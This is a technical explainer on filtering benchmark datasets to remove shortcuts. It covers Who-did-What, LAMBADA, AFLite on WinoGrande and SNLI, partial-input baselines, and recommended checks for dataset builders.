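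Because of this overlap, suppressing the extra baselines required removing few additional questions. Bringing the most-frequent-person rule alone down to 33% would have required removing at least 42% of the questions. Controlling the other three as well raised that share by only about eight percentage points.

It is less clear how much harder the filter made the questions for proper reading systems. Onishi and colleagues compared several neural readers' scores on Who-did-What with their published scores on the CNN dataset. The Attentive Reader scored 53% on Who-did-What and 63% on CNN, and the Gated-Attention Reader scored 57% and 74%. The ranking of the systems also changed. But the datasets differ in other ways, including whether the question comes from a summary of the passage. Scores on the unfiltered questions would have isolated the filter's effect, but Onishi and colleagues do not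 report them.

The human score has a similar limitation. The 84% comes from two annotators and only 100 questions, so the true figure could be from about 76% to 90%. Onishi and colleagues attribute most of the errors to mistakes by the software that recognised names and parsed sentences. They give no human score for the questions before filtering, so it is unclear whether the removals left a larger share of faulty ones. Still, the 84% score shows that most of the remaining questions are answerable, and the best system they tested scored 65%, so there was room for systems to improve.

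### The relaxed training set

Onishi and colleagues also released a second, "relaxed" training set, made with a higher limit *k*. It has 185,978 questions, compared with 127,786 in the standard or "strict" training set. The validation and test sets, with 10,000 questions each, are fully suppressed in both cases.

They do not report the higher limit, but the set sizes allow a rough estimate. If the strict filter removed about half of the training candidates, the relaxed filter kept about 73% of them. The most-frequent-person rule missed only 39% of the original questions, so it must correctly answer at least 46% of the relaxed set. A model trained on that set can still gain a good deal from counting names, though this will not help it on the test.

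Models trained on the relaxed set nevertheless did slightly better on the test. In the original experiments, four neural readers gained between one and three percentage points. Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*, trained four versions of an improved reader on each set. Three gained 1.1 to 1.5 points and one lost 0.4. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Dependent Gated Reading for Cloze-Style Question Answering*, reported that their own reader improved from 72.0% to 72.9%. They also listed five versions of an older reader, whose changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.6. The claim in Onishi's thesis that the relaxed set "uniformly yields better performance" is therefore slightly too strong. Many of these differences are also small for a test of 10,000 questions, where sampling error is about 0.9 points either way on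 a score near 70%.

The scores combine several effects, so the gains do not show that weaker suppression makes better training data. The relaxed set is 46% larger, and more training data usually helps. It also resembles the test less closely, which may lower scores. If the strict set does contain the clue about agreeing baselines, that clue is probably weaker in the relaxed set and so harder to learn.

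A fairer comparison would train the same reader on the strict set and on a random sample of 127,786 questions from the relaxed set, but Onishi and colleagues do not report one. The same program produced the questions in both sets, and the relaxed set keeps more of those that the baselines solve. Ghaeini and colleagues describe the strict set as clean and the relaxed set as noisy, which is misleading if it suggests that the relaxed set has more wrong answers.

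The results give dataset builders little reason to shrink the training data as severely as the test set. Most of the readers did at least as well with the larger training set, and a model that relies on the four baselines can lose marks on the test whichever set it was trained on.

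## Removing every item that scores above a threshold

The builder can score each item by how easily models answer it and remove every item that reaches a chosen cut-off. This is simpler than the rule behind Who-did-What, which sets a target accuracy for each baseline on the finished test and keeps as many items as those targets allow. With a cut-off, the builder judges items one at a time and finds out only afterwards how well the baselines do on what is left. LAMBADA applied a cut-off once. AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering") applies one repeatedly, training new classifiers on the remaining items each time.

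### LAMBADA's automatic filter

Paperno and colleagues took LAMBADA's passages from unpublished novels because general knowledge and outside sources would help little in guessing the words. They reserved half of their 5,325 novels for training models and took the test passages from the other half, so that a model could not learn about a character from elsewhere in the same book. Each passage is a final sentence plus just enough complete sentences before it to reach 50 words, counting punctuation marks as words.

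The four language models in the filter were a 4-gram model, a simple neural network and two recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Paperno and colleagues removed a passage if any of the four gave its last word a probability of 0.00175 or more.

That is about 1 in 570, which is high for a single word because a language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of words. If it gave 60,000 words equal probability, each would get about a hundredth of the cut-off. At most 571 words can reach the cut-off at once, and the word a model ranks first almost always does. The rule therefore removes practically every passage that one of the models would have answered correctly. It also removes many in which a model ranked the right word only, say, fiftieth.

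### The human stages

Paperno and colleagues then showed a random sample of the remaining passages, more than 200,000 of them, to paid workers online.

1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. This stage eliminated 84–86% of the sample.
2. If the first person was right, a second person did the same. This eliminated another 6–7% of the sample.
3. If both were right, up to ten other people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them found the word, the passage was out. This eliminated another 3–5%.

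About 1 in 25 passages survived, which left 10,022. Paperno and colleagues used a second reader because a pilot study had shown that a single correct guess sometimes came from an unusually lucky or able person. Only the exact original word counted as correct, so readers must have made sensible guesses for some of the rejected passages. Paperno and colleagues considered accepting synonyms, but deciding which other words fit each passage would have been difficult and expensive.

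Each item in the finished set cost $1.24 on average. Workers earned 2.2 cents for each full passage, so the first stage cost about 55 cents per surviving item, nearly all of it spent on passages that failed. Paperno and colleagues considered running the stages in other orders, but these would have cost more.

Between 7% and 10% of the sample reached the third stage, and roughly half of those passages failed it because someone could guess the word from the last sentence, even though all four models had given that word a probability below 0.2%. When language models of that period failed to predict a word, this was therefore weak evidence that nearby text was not enough to guess it. Without the third stage, about half of the passages in LAMBADA would have had this shortcut.

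### First results on LAMBADA

Paperno and colleagues tested five language models that had not been used as filters, though some were of the same kinds as the filters. They also built a control set of about 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels.

| Method | LAMBADA | Control set |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 0.1% | 19.1% |
| N-gram model that favours words already in the passage | 0.1% | 19.1% |
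| Recurrent network | 0% | 15.4% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory | 0% | 21.9% |
| Memory network, which can look back at stored text | 0% | 8.5% |
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% | 0% |

The control set shows that most of these models were competent for their time. On LAMBADA, all of them did worse than picking a capitalised word at random, which sometimes works because many answers are names from the passage. The models also ranked the right word lower on LAMBADA. The LSTM typically placed it 324th, compared with 12th on the control set.

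Paperno and colleagues conceded that standard language models fail on LAMBADA by design, but argued that the test was still fair because people can solve it, so a model that really understands language should be able to as well. This is reasonable, but the scores of zero don't show how much context these models can use, because the automatic filter would have produced low scores even if the models had used context fairly well.

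It is also unclear how much of the drop the automatic filter caused. Unlike the control set, LAMBADA was filtered by both models and people, and the third human stage would have lowered the scores by itself. Paperno and colleagues had a sample of 5,000 passages that had passed only the automatic filter, which they used to study the types of words. They do not report model scores on that sample, which would have separated the two effects.

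### AFLite and its first use

*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite to filter a large collection of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve easily. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. WinoGrande replaces the pronoun with a blank and offers the two nouns as choices.

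Paid workers wrote about 77,000 of these questions, mostly in near-identical pairs like the one above, and other workers approved 53,000. One check was that nobody could answer the question just by associating words near the pronoun. AFLite is meant to catch patterns that such checks miss, ones that run through thousands of questions, without anyone having to identify them first.

The description below uses the notation from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), which analyses the method in more detail.

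1. Train a large model on a small sample of the items, then discard that sample. Use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers, called its features. This happens only once.
2. Pick *t* items at random. Train a simple classifier on them to predict the answer from the features, and record its predictions for all the other items.
3. Repeat step 2 for *m* random splits. An item's **predictability score** is the fraction of these predictions that were right, counting only the splits in which the item was not used for training.
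4. Remove the *k* items with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than *k* have a score of at least τ.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than *k* items reach τ, or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size *n*.

AFLite is "lightweight" because it runs the large model only at the start. The replacement procedure behind SWAG retrains its model in every round, which would be very slow with a large model. AFLite retrains only linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the features and are quick to fit.

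For WinoGrande the large model was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on 5,000 questions, used 1,000 more to check the training, and discarded all 6,000. They filtered the other 47,000 with *t* = 10,000, *m* = 64, *k* = 500 and τ = 0.75, which left 12,282 questions, or 26%. At 500 questions a round, the filtering must have taken about 70 rounds and nearly 4,500 classifiers. The scores also became less precise, because a typical question was outside the training sample in about 50 of the 64 splits at the start but only about 12 by the end.

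In one pair that AFLite removed, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. "Them" refers to the balls in the first version and the blocks in the second. Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that a model can answer by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loved. They regard this as a shortcut, one that counts of single words would miss. Whether it is a shortcut is debatable, since knowing that animals play with what excites them is arguably a small piece of common sense. Running AFLite cannot settle the question, because it measures only whether an answer is predictable, not why.

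Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with random removal and with a filter based on word associations. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the distribution of features differed between items whose first choice was correct and items whose second choice was correct. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random removal, 2.42 after the word-association filter and 0.12 after AFLite. The comparison favours AFLite because it uses the same RoBERTa features that AFLite used to select items for removal.

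RoBERTa scored 50.0% on the filtered test, the same as guessing, when given only the few words around the blank. With the full sentence it scored 79.1%, but only after training on 40,938 questions that included the ones AFLite had removed. When trained on only the 9,248 filtered training questions, it scored at chance. Training on 10,234 questions from the larger set gave 74.7%, so the small size of the filtered set was not the main reason. A model could learn little about the questions AFLite kept by training on others it kept, but could learn to answer many of them by training on the larger set.

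### One round on five items

Suppose each of five items is a pair of sentences, and the answer is whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Each item has only one feature, a number from 0 to 10. For each answer, the classifier averages the feature over the training items with that answer. It then predicts the answer whose average is closer to the test item's feature. If all its training items have the same answer, it always predicts that answer.

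With *t* = 3, each split trains on three items and tests the other two. There are ten possible splits, and each item is tested in four of them. In one split, the training items are 2, 4 and 5. The average feature is (3 + 7)/2 = 5 for "follows" and 10 for "contradicts". Item 1, at 0, and item 3, at 6, are both closer to 5, so the classifier predicts "follows" for both. It is right about item 1 and wrong about item 3.

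| Item | Feature | Answer | Right predictions out of 4 | Predictability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | follows | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | follows | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6 | contradicts | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 7 | follows | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 10 | contradicts | 3 | 0.75 |

Items 1, 2 and 5 reach τ = 0.75. If *k* = 2, AFLite removes items 1 and 2 and scores the others again. With three items left, the classifier in this example trains on two and predicts the third (a real run keeps *t* fixed and stops well before this point). When it trains on items 3 and 4, it predicts "follows" for item 5, because 10 is closer to 7 than to 6. This prediction is wrong, so item 5's score drops from 0.75 to zero and the item stays. A single pass that removed everything at or above τ would have discarded item 5.

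The classifier now gets items 3 and 4 wrong as well, so its accuracy is 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reversing its predictions would make all three correct. This is less likely with thousands of items, because new classifiers can learn a reversed pattern as easily as the original. The items that fit the reversed pattern would then get high scores, and later rounds would remove them.

### Representation bias as a sum over items

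The theory behind AFLite starts from **representation bias**, a measure of the whole set. Le Bras and colleagues define it as the best accuracy that a given family of classifiers can reach on held-out items using only the features. In practice, they use the average accuracy over random splits.

Let *S* be the set of items and *T* a random held-out part of it, always of the same size. Let *f*(*i*, *T*) be 1 if the classifier trained on the rest of *S* answers item *i* correctly, and 0 if not. Its accuracy on *T* is the sum of *f*(*i*, *T*) over the items in *T*, divided by |*T*|, the number of items in *T*. The representation bias *R* is the average of this accuracy over every possible *T*:

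*R* = average over *T* of [ (1/|*T*|) Σ *f*(*i*, *T*), summed over items *i* in *T* ].

This is a fact about the whole set and does not tell the builder which items to remove. But the order of averaging can be swapped, so that the calculation takes one item at a time and averages over the splits that hold it out. An item is in *T* with probability |*T*|/|*S*|. When it is, the average of *f*(*i*, *T*) is its predictability score, *s*(*i*). So

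*R* = Σ (1/|*T*|) × (|*T*|/|*S*|) × *s*(*i*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *s*(*i*), summed over all items in *S*.

The representation bias is the average of the predictability scores. In the example, it is (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.75)/5 = 0.6, which matches the 12 correct predictions out of 20. Each item contributes its score divided by |*S*|, so items 1 and 2 contribute the most.

The ideal filter would find the subset of at least *n* items with the lowest representation bias. The bias of one subset is easy to calculate by adding up scores, but there are far too many subsets to try them all. The builder also can't delete all the highest scorers at once, because each removal changes the training data and therefore the other scores, as it did for item 5. AFLite instead removes a batch of high-scoring items, rescores the rest and repeats. Le Bras and colleagues describe this as a practical approximation, and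 note that a version that calculated the effect of each removal in advance could do better but would be slower.

### What AFLite does to accuracy

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data, where they knew what the shortcut was. The items were points in two rings, one for each answer, which a flexible classifier can separate but a linear one cannot. They gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the answer, and gave the rest random numbers instead. With the widest gap between the rings, filtering reduced the linear classifier's score from 83.5% to 50.7% and the flexible one's from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the narrowest gap, the linear classifier fell from 75.4% to 53.4% and the flexible one from 83.8% to 70.7%. AFLite had removed most of the shortcut and left a task that was still solvable. Some of the flexible classifier's loss is expected, since it had been using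 the extra features too.

The main test on real data was SNLI, a task in which a model picks one of three answers about a pair of sentences. Le Bras and colleagues filtered it three times, each time with features from a stronger model. They filtered both the training and test items, so each model in the table was trained and tested on the same kind of data.

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | AFLite, ESIM features | AFLite, BERT features | AFLite, RoBERTa features |
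|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

With the strongest features, RoBERTa's accuracy fell 30 points, from 92.6% to 62.6%. Human accuracy fell much less. Judging by the random subset, having less training data accounts for only about four of those points. Most of the other 26 must come from which items AFLite kept, but the table doesn't separate the effect of harder test items from that of less useful training items.

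Filtering also makes the set harder for models other than the one that supplied the features. ESIM was a much weaker system than RoBERTa, yet RoBERTa scored almost 14 points lower on a set filtered with ESIM's features than on the original. The filter therefore does more than select items that one particular model happens to get wrong. Still, RoBERTa's score fell more than twice as much when the filter used its own features.

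Results on other datasets were similar. RoBERTa fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI, which applies the SNLI task to more kinds of writing, and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. (The paper's results table swaps the two dataset names, but the text is probably right, because Phang and colleagues report 89.6% for the same model on unfiltered MultiNLI.) On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best model fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, compared with 78.8% for a random subset of the same size.

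### Whether repetition is worth it

Le Bras and colleagues also made a subset of SNLI by using a single model to remove the most predictable items all at once. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on it, against 62.6% on the AFLite subset of the same size. They offer this as evidence for filtering in repeated rounds, and it is suggestive. But AFLite also used 64 classifiers per round instead of one model, so part of the 9.5-point difference could come from steadier predictability scores.

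*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) isolates repetition better. The researchers filtered a version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each of the 790 questions in this version has one true and one false answer. True answers contain words such as "no" and "nothing" more often than false ones. A classifier given only six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negative words, picked out the true ones 69% of the time.

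Their filter removes the question that most reinforces this pattern, refits the classifier and repeats. They compared it with a version that ranked all the questions once, by the same formula, and removed them in that order. They measured how much of the pattern remained by the chance that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one. This chance is 0.715 on the full set, and would be 0.5 if the features didn't help predict which answers are true. The one-time ranking never brought it below 0.583, however many questions it removed. The filter with refitting brought it to 0.51 and still kept 401 questions.

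The likely reason is that the first classifier relies mostly on the strongest pattern. Once the filter has removed the worst examples of that pattern, the most useful one is a weaker pattern that the original ranking does not reflect. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a related reason for rescoring after each batch: removing questions can create new patterns.

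Repeating the filter matters less when a builder filters only the test items. Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to do this. They trained the classifiers on training items only, used them to score the test items too, and removed every test item that reached τ, with no limit of *k* per round. The first round usually removed more than half of the test items, and later rounds removed far fewer. Most of their models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI items, but after filtering with one of the strongest models, none of the models scored above 45%. Guessing gives about 33%.

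Researchers who use a repeated filter also still need to know what the shortcut is. Brown and colleagues applied a loop like AFLite's to VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Over half of its counting questions have the answer "2", so a model can do fairly well without watching the videos. Their filter used only the text and statistics about the answers to other questions. They judged it by how much a model's score improved with the video, since this gap should widen if the filter removes questions that can be answered without the video.

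The gap was initially 12.4 points. Removing 54% of the questions with the loop widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7, depending on how many of each type Brown and colleagues removed, while removing as many at random left it at about 12.3. Rules they wrote by hand for each question type removed the same number and widened the gap to 16.7. Comparing with random removal takes little effort and is worth copying. On MMMU, the loop widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, but 1,000 random removals produced gaps from 4.6 to 8.8, so the increase may be due to chance.

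### Compared with filtering to a target accuracy

| | Target accuracy (Who-did-What) | One cut-off (LAMBADA) | Repeated cut-off (AFLite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the builder needs | each baseline's answer to every item | each model's probability for the right answer | features from a large model, and enough items to train classifiers |
| What the builder limits | each baseline's accuracy on the whole set | the probability of any single answer | the predictability of any single item, or the final size |
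| Filter's accuracy afterwards | at or below the target | about zero | near chance for newly trained classifiers |

The rule that Onishi and colleagues used has an exact best solution because its baselines are fixed. Whether the most-frequent-name rule solves a question does not depend on which other questions are in the set. AFLite's classifiers learn from the other items, so the builder has to accept an approximation of the best subset. But AFLite can find patterns that nobody thought of, whereas suppressing four chosen baselines did not stop systems from exploiting word overlap in Who-did-What.

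However, AFLite doesn't guarantee that any particular baseline will score poorly after filtering. On the filtered SNLI, a RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence still scored 48.5%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, although some of the gap may reflect a change in how common each answer was. A builder concerned about a specific shortcut should therefore measure how well a model scores using only that shortcut, and can control the shortcut more reliably by setting a limit on that score.

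All three methods can leave a baseline below chance, but for different reasons. The target rule can do so only if the builder sets no lower limit. A single cut-off that removes everything a fixed model solves will always leave that model at zero, so people could rule out its answers on a multiple-choice test. This matters much less in LAMBADA, because someone with the four filter models could rule out every word to which any of them gave a probability of 0.00175 or more and still have tens of thousands of words left.

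With AFLite, new classifiers tend to score near chance, for the reason given in the five-item example. Models that learned the original pattern elsewhere may do worse than guessing, because AFLite has removed many of the items that fit it. Phang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why their weakest models did slightly better on sets filtered with strong models than on sets filtered with weak ones. A weak filter model may rely on the same simple rules as these models, and would then leave mostly items that break those rules.

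Namjoo and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their filter runs repeatedly, like AFLite, but stops once the classifier's performance on the whole set falls to a chosen limit. It then restores any removed questions that the limit allows, which recovered 89 of the 476 questions in the version they recommend. The classifier scores 0.528 on that version, compared with 0.603 when they used AFLite to cut the set to the same size. They concede that this is unsurprising. Their filter targets exactly the six features that the comparison measures, while AFLite removed the questions that were easiest to predict from a language model's features.

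## Testing whether shortcuts remain after filtering

To test whether shortcuts remain, the builder runs shallow methods that were not used in the filtering and compares each score with chance and with the score of a model that sees the whole item. Low scores from the baselines used in the filter are little evidence that the set is free of shortcuts, because those baselines are bound to score poorly after the items they solve are removed.

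Onishi and colleagues ran several such methods on Who-did-What, where chance is 32%. The word-overlap rule scored 47%. Two other ways of matching the question's words to the passage scored 46% and 48% separately and 51% together. An older system built on hand-designed language features scored 52%. All these methods use the question as well as the passage, so it is debatable whether they are shortcuts or a crude kind of reading. Testing a model without the question gives a clearer result.

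### Who-did-What with part of the item missing

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained the Gated-Attention Reader on Who-did-What with either the question or the passage made uninformative. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the passage's original answer. For the question-only version, they replaced each passage with gibberish and scattered the candidate names through it.

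| What the reader could use | Strict training set | Relaxed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 67.0% | 69.1% |
| Passage only | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Question only | 41.8% | 50.0% |

The four suppressed baselines scored 32% or 33%. With the strict training set, the passage-only reader beat chance by 20 points and the full reader beat it by 35, so the passage-only reader achieved more than half of the full reader's gain over chance without seeing the question.

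Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the models memorise facts about particular people, but they did not test this. Such memorisation could plausibly explain the question-only score. For example, the Tottenham question mentions "the Bulgaria striker", so a model doesn't need the passage if it has learned from other questions that Dimitar Berbatov is a Bulgarian striker. The question-only score also rose by eight points with the relaxed training set, which has 46% more questions from which to learn such facts.

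Memorisation explains the passage-only score less well. That score did not rise with the larger training set. A passage-only reader also scored 38.3% on the CNN dataset, where guessing would probably score only a few per cent because the passages contain 26 names on average. CNN replaces names with arbitrary codes, so the reader must have used something other than knowledge of the people. On Who-did-What, the passage-only reader may have combined clues that the filter controlled only one at a time, such as whether the person named first is also the person named most often. Retraining it with coded names would show how much memorisation contributes.

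Kaushik and Lipton recommend that papers introducing a dataset publish model scores without the question and, separately, without the passage, and that later papers reporting improvements do the same. Otherwise, a new model may seem better at connecting questions with passages when it is only better at guessing from the passage alone.

### LAMBADA and the form of the answer

LAMBADA's near-zero baseline scores came partly from the original test setup, which let language models choose any word in their vocabulary. Chu and colleagues noticed that the right word occurs earlier in the passage in 83% of the items, so they made the baselines choose from the words in the passage, leaving out very common ones such as "the".

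| Method | LAMBADA, any word | LAMBADA, passage words only | Control items with the answer in the passage, passage words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 0.1% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| LSTM | 0% | 9.2% | 16.9% |
| Most frequent word | n/a | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Random word | n/a | 5.6% | 2.2% |

Restricting answers to words in the passage may not explain the whole rise, because Chu and colleagues also trained their models on different passages, in which the last word had appeared earlier. The restriction also raises the score from guessing. A random word from the passage is right 5.6% of the time, so the n-gram model's 10.7% is about twice chance.

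A model restricted to words in the passage can be right on at most 83% of LAMBADA. On those items the n-gram model's accuracy is 10.7/0.83, or about 13%, compared with 16% on the control items whose answers are also in the passage. The LSTM's figures are 11% and 17%. LAMBADA is therefore only moderately harder than ordinary fiction for these models when the answer is in the passage and they must choose from its words. The original scores, 0.1% against 19.1% for the n-gram model, suggested a far larger difference. LAMBADA's automatic filter had removed nearly every passage in which a language model's top prediction was right, and the restriction rules out many of those top predictions.

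Choosing the most frequent word gave the right answer more often than either language model in the table. Only 14.1% of the control items have their answer in the passage, so the automatic and human filtering together made repeated words far more common as answers, which anyone who knows about it can exploit.

An annotator who examined 100 LAMBADA items also found nine in which the last sentence clearly needed a name and the passage contained only one. A neural reader solved eight of them. The human check could not have caught this shortcut, because people who saw only the last sentence could tell that a name was needed but not which one.

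### What AFLite left behind

AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on a large model's features and removes the items they predict most reliably. Le Bras and colleagues tested the remaining items by retraining RoBERTa on only part of each one. For SNLI and MultiNLI, they gave it only the second sentence, called the hypothesis. For QNLI, they left out the question and gave it only the sentence that might answer it.

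| Dataset | Chance | Part of the item, before and after filtering | Whole item, before and after filtering | Partial-input model's share of the full model's lead over chance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 33% | 72.0%, 48.5% | 92.6%, 62.6% | 65%, 52% |
| MultiNLI | 33% | 60.3%, 44.4% | 90.3%, 66.2% | 47%, 34% |
| QNLI | 50% | 63.9%, 59.4% | 93.7%, 77.7% | 32%, 34% |

(The MultiNLI and QNLI rows again correct the apparent swap of names in the published table.)

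On SNLI, the hypothesis-only model's score fell 23.5 points to 48.5% after filtering. Training on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set lowered its score by only 1.6 points, so most of the drop came from the choice of items. The chance level of one third may be too low a standard for judging the 48.5%, because Le Bras and colleagues mention that the filtered set has many more "neutral" items than "contradiction" items. If 45% of the items were neutral, for example, a model that always answered "neutral" would score 45%. A builder should therefore report the score from always giving the most common answer as well as the chance level.

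The last column shows how much of the full model's lead over chance a partial-input model can match. This share fell on SNLI and MultiNLI. On QNLI, AFLite made the task harder but did not reduce the share of the lead that the shortcut could explain.

### Why a low score does not show that a set is clean

A partial-input baseline can detect only shortcuts in the part it sees. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with an altered version of SNLI. They added one of three code words, A, C or E, to the first sentence of each item and one of B, D or F to the second. The pair of code words gave away the answer:

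| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | follows | neither | contradicts |
| **C** | contradicts | follows | neither |
| **E** | neither | contradicts | follows |

Each code word appears with all three answers, so neither word alone predicts the answer. A model that uses only the code words will score at chance if it sees one sentence and 100% if it sees both. Testing each sentence separately would therefore miss the shortcut. The single nouns that helped a hypothesis-only model on the real SNLI, such as "camera", are a milder case.

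A baseline can also miss shortcuts because it is too weak. The classifiers used to build SWAG scored near chance on it by the end of filtering. But when Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG items without the sentence that sets the scene, BERT scored 74.9%, compared with 85.4% on the full items and 25% for guessing. A model trained on full items scored 71.7% when they removed that sentence only at test time. A builder who does not retrain the model on the shortened items will therefore tend to underestimate the shortcut.

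Repeating an old test with stronger models can change the result. In the same experiments, BERT scored 29.9% on the ARC Challenge Set when it saw only the answer choices, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models only the choices from 1,000 ARC questions. All 12 scored clearly above chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7%.

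### Answering without the question

HellaSwag's creators replaced wrong endings until BERT could no longer pick out the real ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025; first released as *What the HellaSwag?*) tested models on the four endings without the question text. On average, 68% of the models' choices were the same as when they saw the question. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 87% with the question and 65% without it, counting the ending it gave the highest probability as its answer.

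Ten models all answered the same 18% of the items correctly without seeing the question. Ten independent guessers would almost never all be right on a four-choice item, so these items share something the models can use. A likely cause is the poor quality of the wrong endings, which an early GPT model wrote. Chizhov and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the items and checked a sample against human judgements. They found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the questions, including one about a car with the phrase "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

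The models might also have seen HellaSwag during training. But many of the unchanged choices were wrong, which memorised answers would not explain.

The 68% figure includes choices that were wrong both times, and it does not show that the models ignore the question when they have it. For OLMo 2, adding the question corrected 23% of the answers and changed 1% from right to wrong. A builder should report both numbers, because the accuracy gain of 22 points is only the difference between them.

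Chizhov and colleagues ran the same check on WinoGrande, which AFLite had filtered. Another model, Gemma 3, scored 58.9% with the sentence and 49.8% without it, where guessing gives 50%. The result is reassuring, but filtering may have contributed little to it. WinoGrande's choices are single words, so a model has very little to exploit without the sentence.

An item can be sound even if a model answers it correctly without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues examined 180 written explanations that three models gave while answering ARC questions from the choices alone. Sometimes the models relied on superficial cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Their guesses at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when they chose the right answer, compared with 9% when they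 chose a wrong one. The explanations passed several checks for consistency, but they may not show how the models reached their answers. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions before.

Reading such explanations can help a builder decide whether to repair an item. One question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only choice not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the right answer.

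Answer choices can also help a model that sees the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the choices than when they had to write their own answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on four medical benchmarks and found that removing the choices widened the average gap between smaller and larger models from 10.1 to 13.4 points. No partial-input baseline would reveal this effect, because the models use the question and the choices together.

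### Training on the test set

A model may fail to answer a question without the picture because it has not yet learned the test's patterns. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that builders train a model on the test set before releasing the test. They split the test into five parts, trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of them, and scored it on the fifth. After five rounds, each holding out a different part, every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it.

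| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU, multiple choice only | 34.2 | 33.6 |

(For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability given to the right answer. For numerical ones, it measures how close the answer was.)

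Before training, the model did about equally well on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar, whose builders had removed questions that language models could answer without the images, and by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench. Testing the model without images, but also without training it first, would not have shown this difference. Some shortcuts are very simple. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them.

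MMMU shows why a builder needs both tests. Training on its questions did not raise Qwen's score, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o probably relied on general knowledge, which training on the test set is not designed to detect.

This procedure gives the text-only model correct answers that a model taking the test would not have. The shortcut can still matter in practice, because training data from the same source may contain the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained another model on 10,000 questions about different rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it.

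Removing VSI-Bench questions with their hand-written rules lowered this trained model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. They did not repeat the five-part test on the reduced set, so they may have missed any new patterns the removals created.

### Which tests to run, and when to filter again

These results suggest five checks on the finished set:

1. **Run simple rules that the filter did not use.** Examples are choosing the longest answer, the most common answer or the answer that shares most words with the question. Include combinations of the filtered rules, such as following one only when it disagrees with another.
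2. **Change the form of the answer.** If models normally write their own answers, restrict them to likely candidates, such as words from the passage. If they normally choose from a list, remove the list. Recalculate chance each time.
3. **Train a model without each part that the test is supposed to require.** Use a strong, current model and train it on the reduced items. If there is no training set, train on part of the test and score the rest, keeping questions about the same passage or image together.
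4. **Give back a little of the missing part**, such as one noun from the missing sentence. A large gain from something that should not be enough to answer the question suggests a shortcut that the previous check missed.
5. **Score a full-input model on the same items, and repeat all the checks on the control set.** This shows how much of the shortcut the filter removed.

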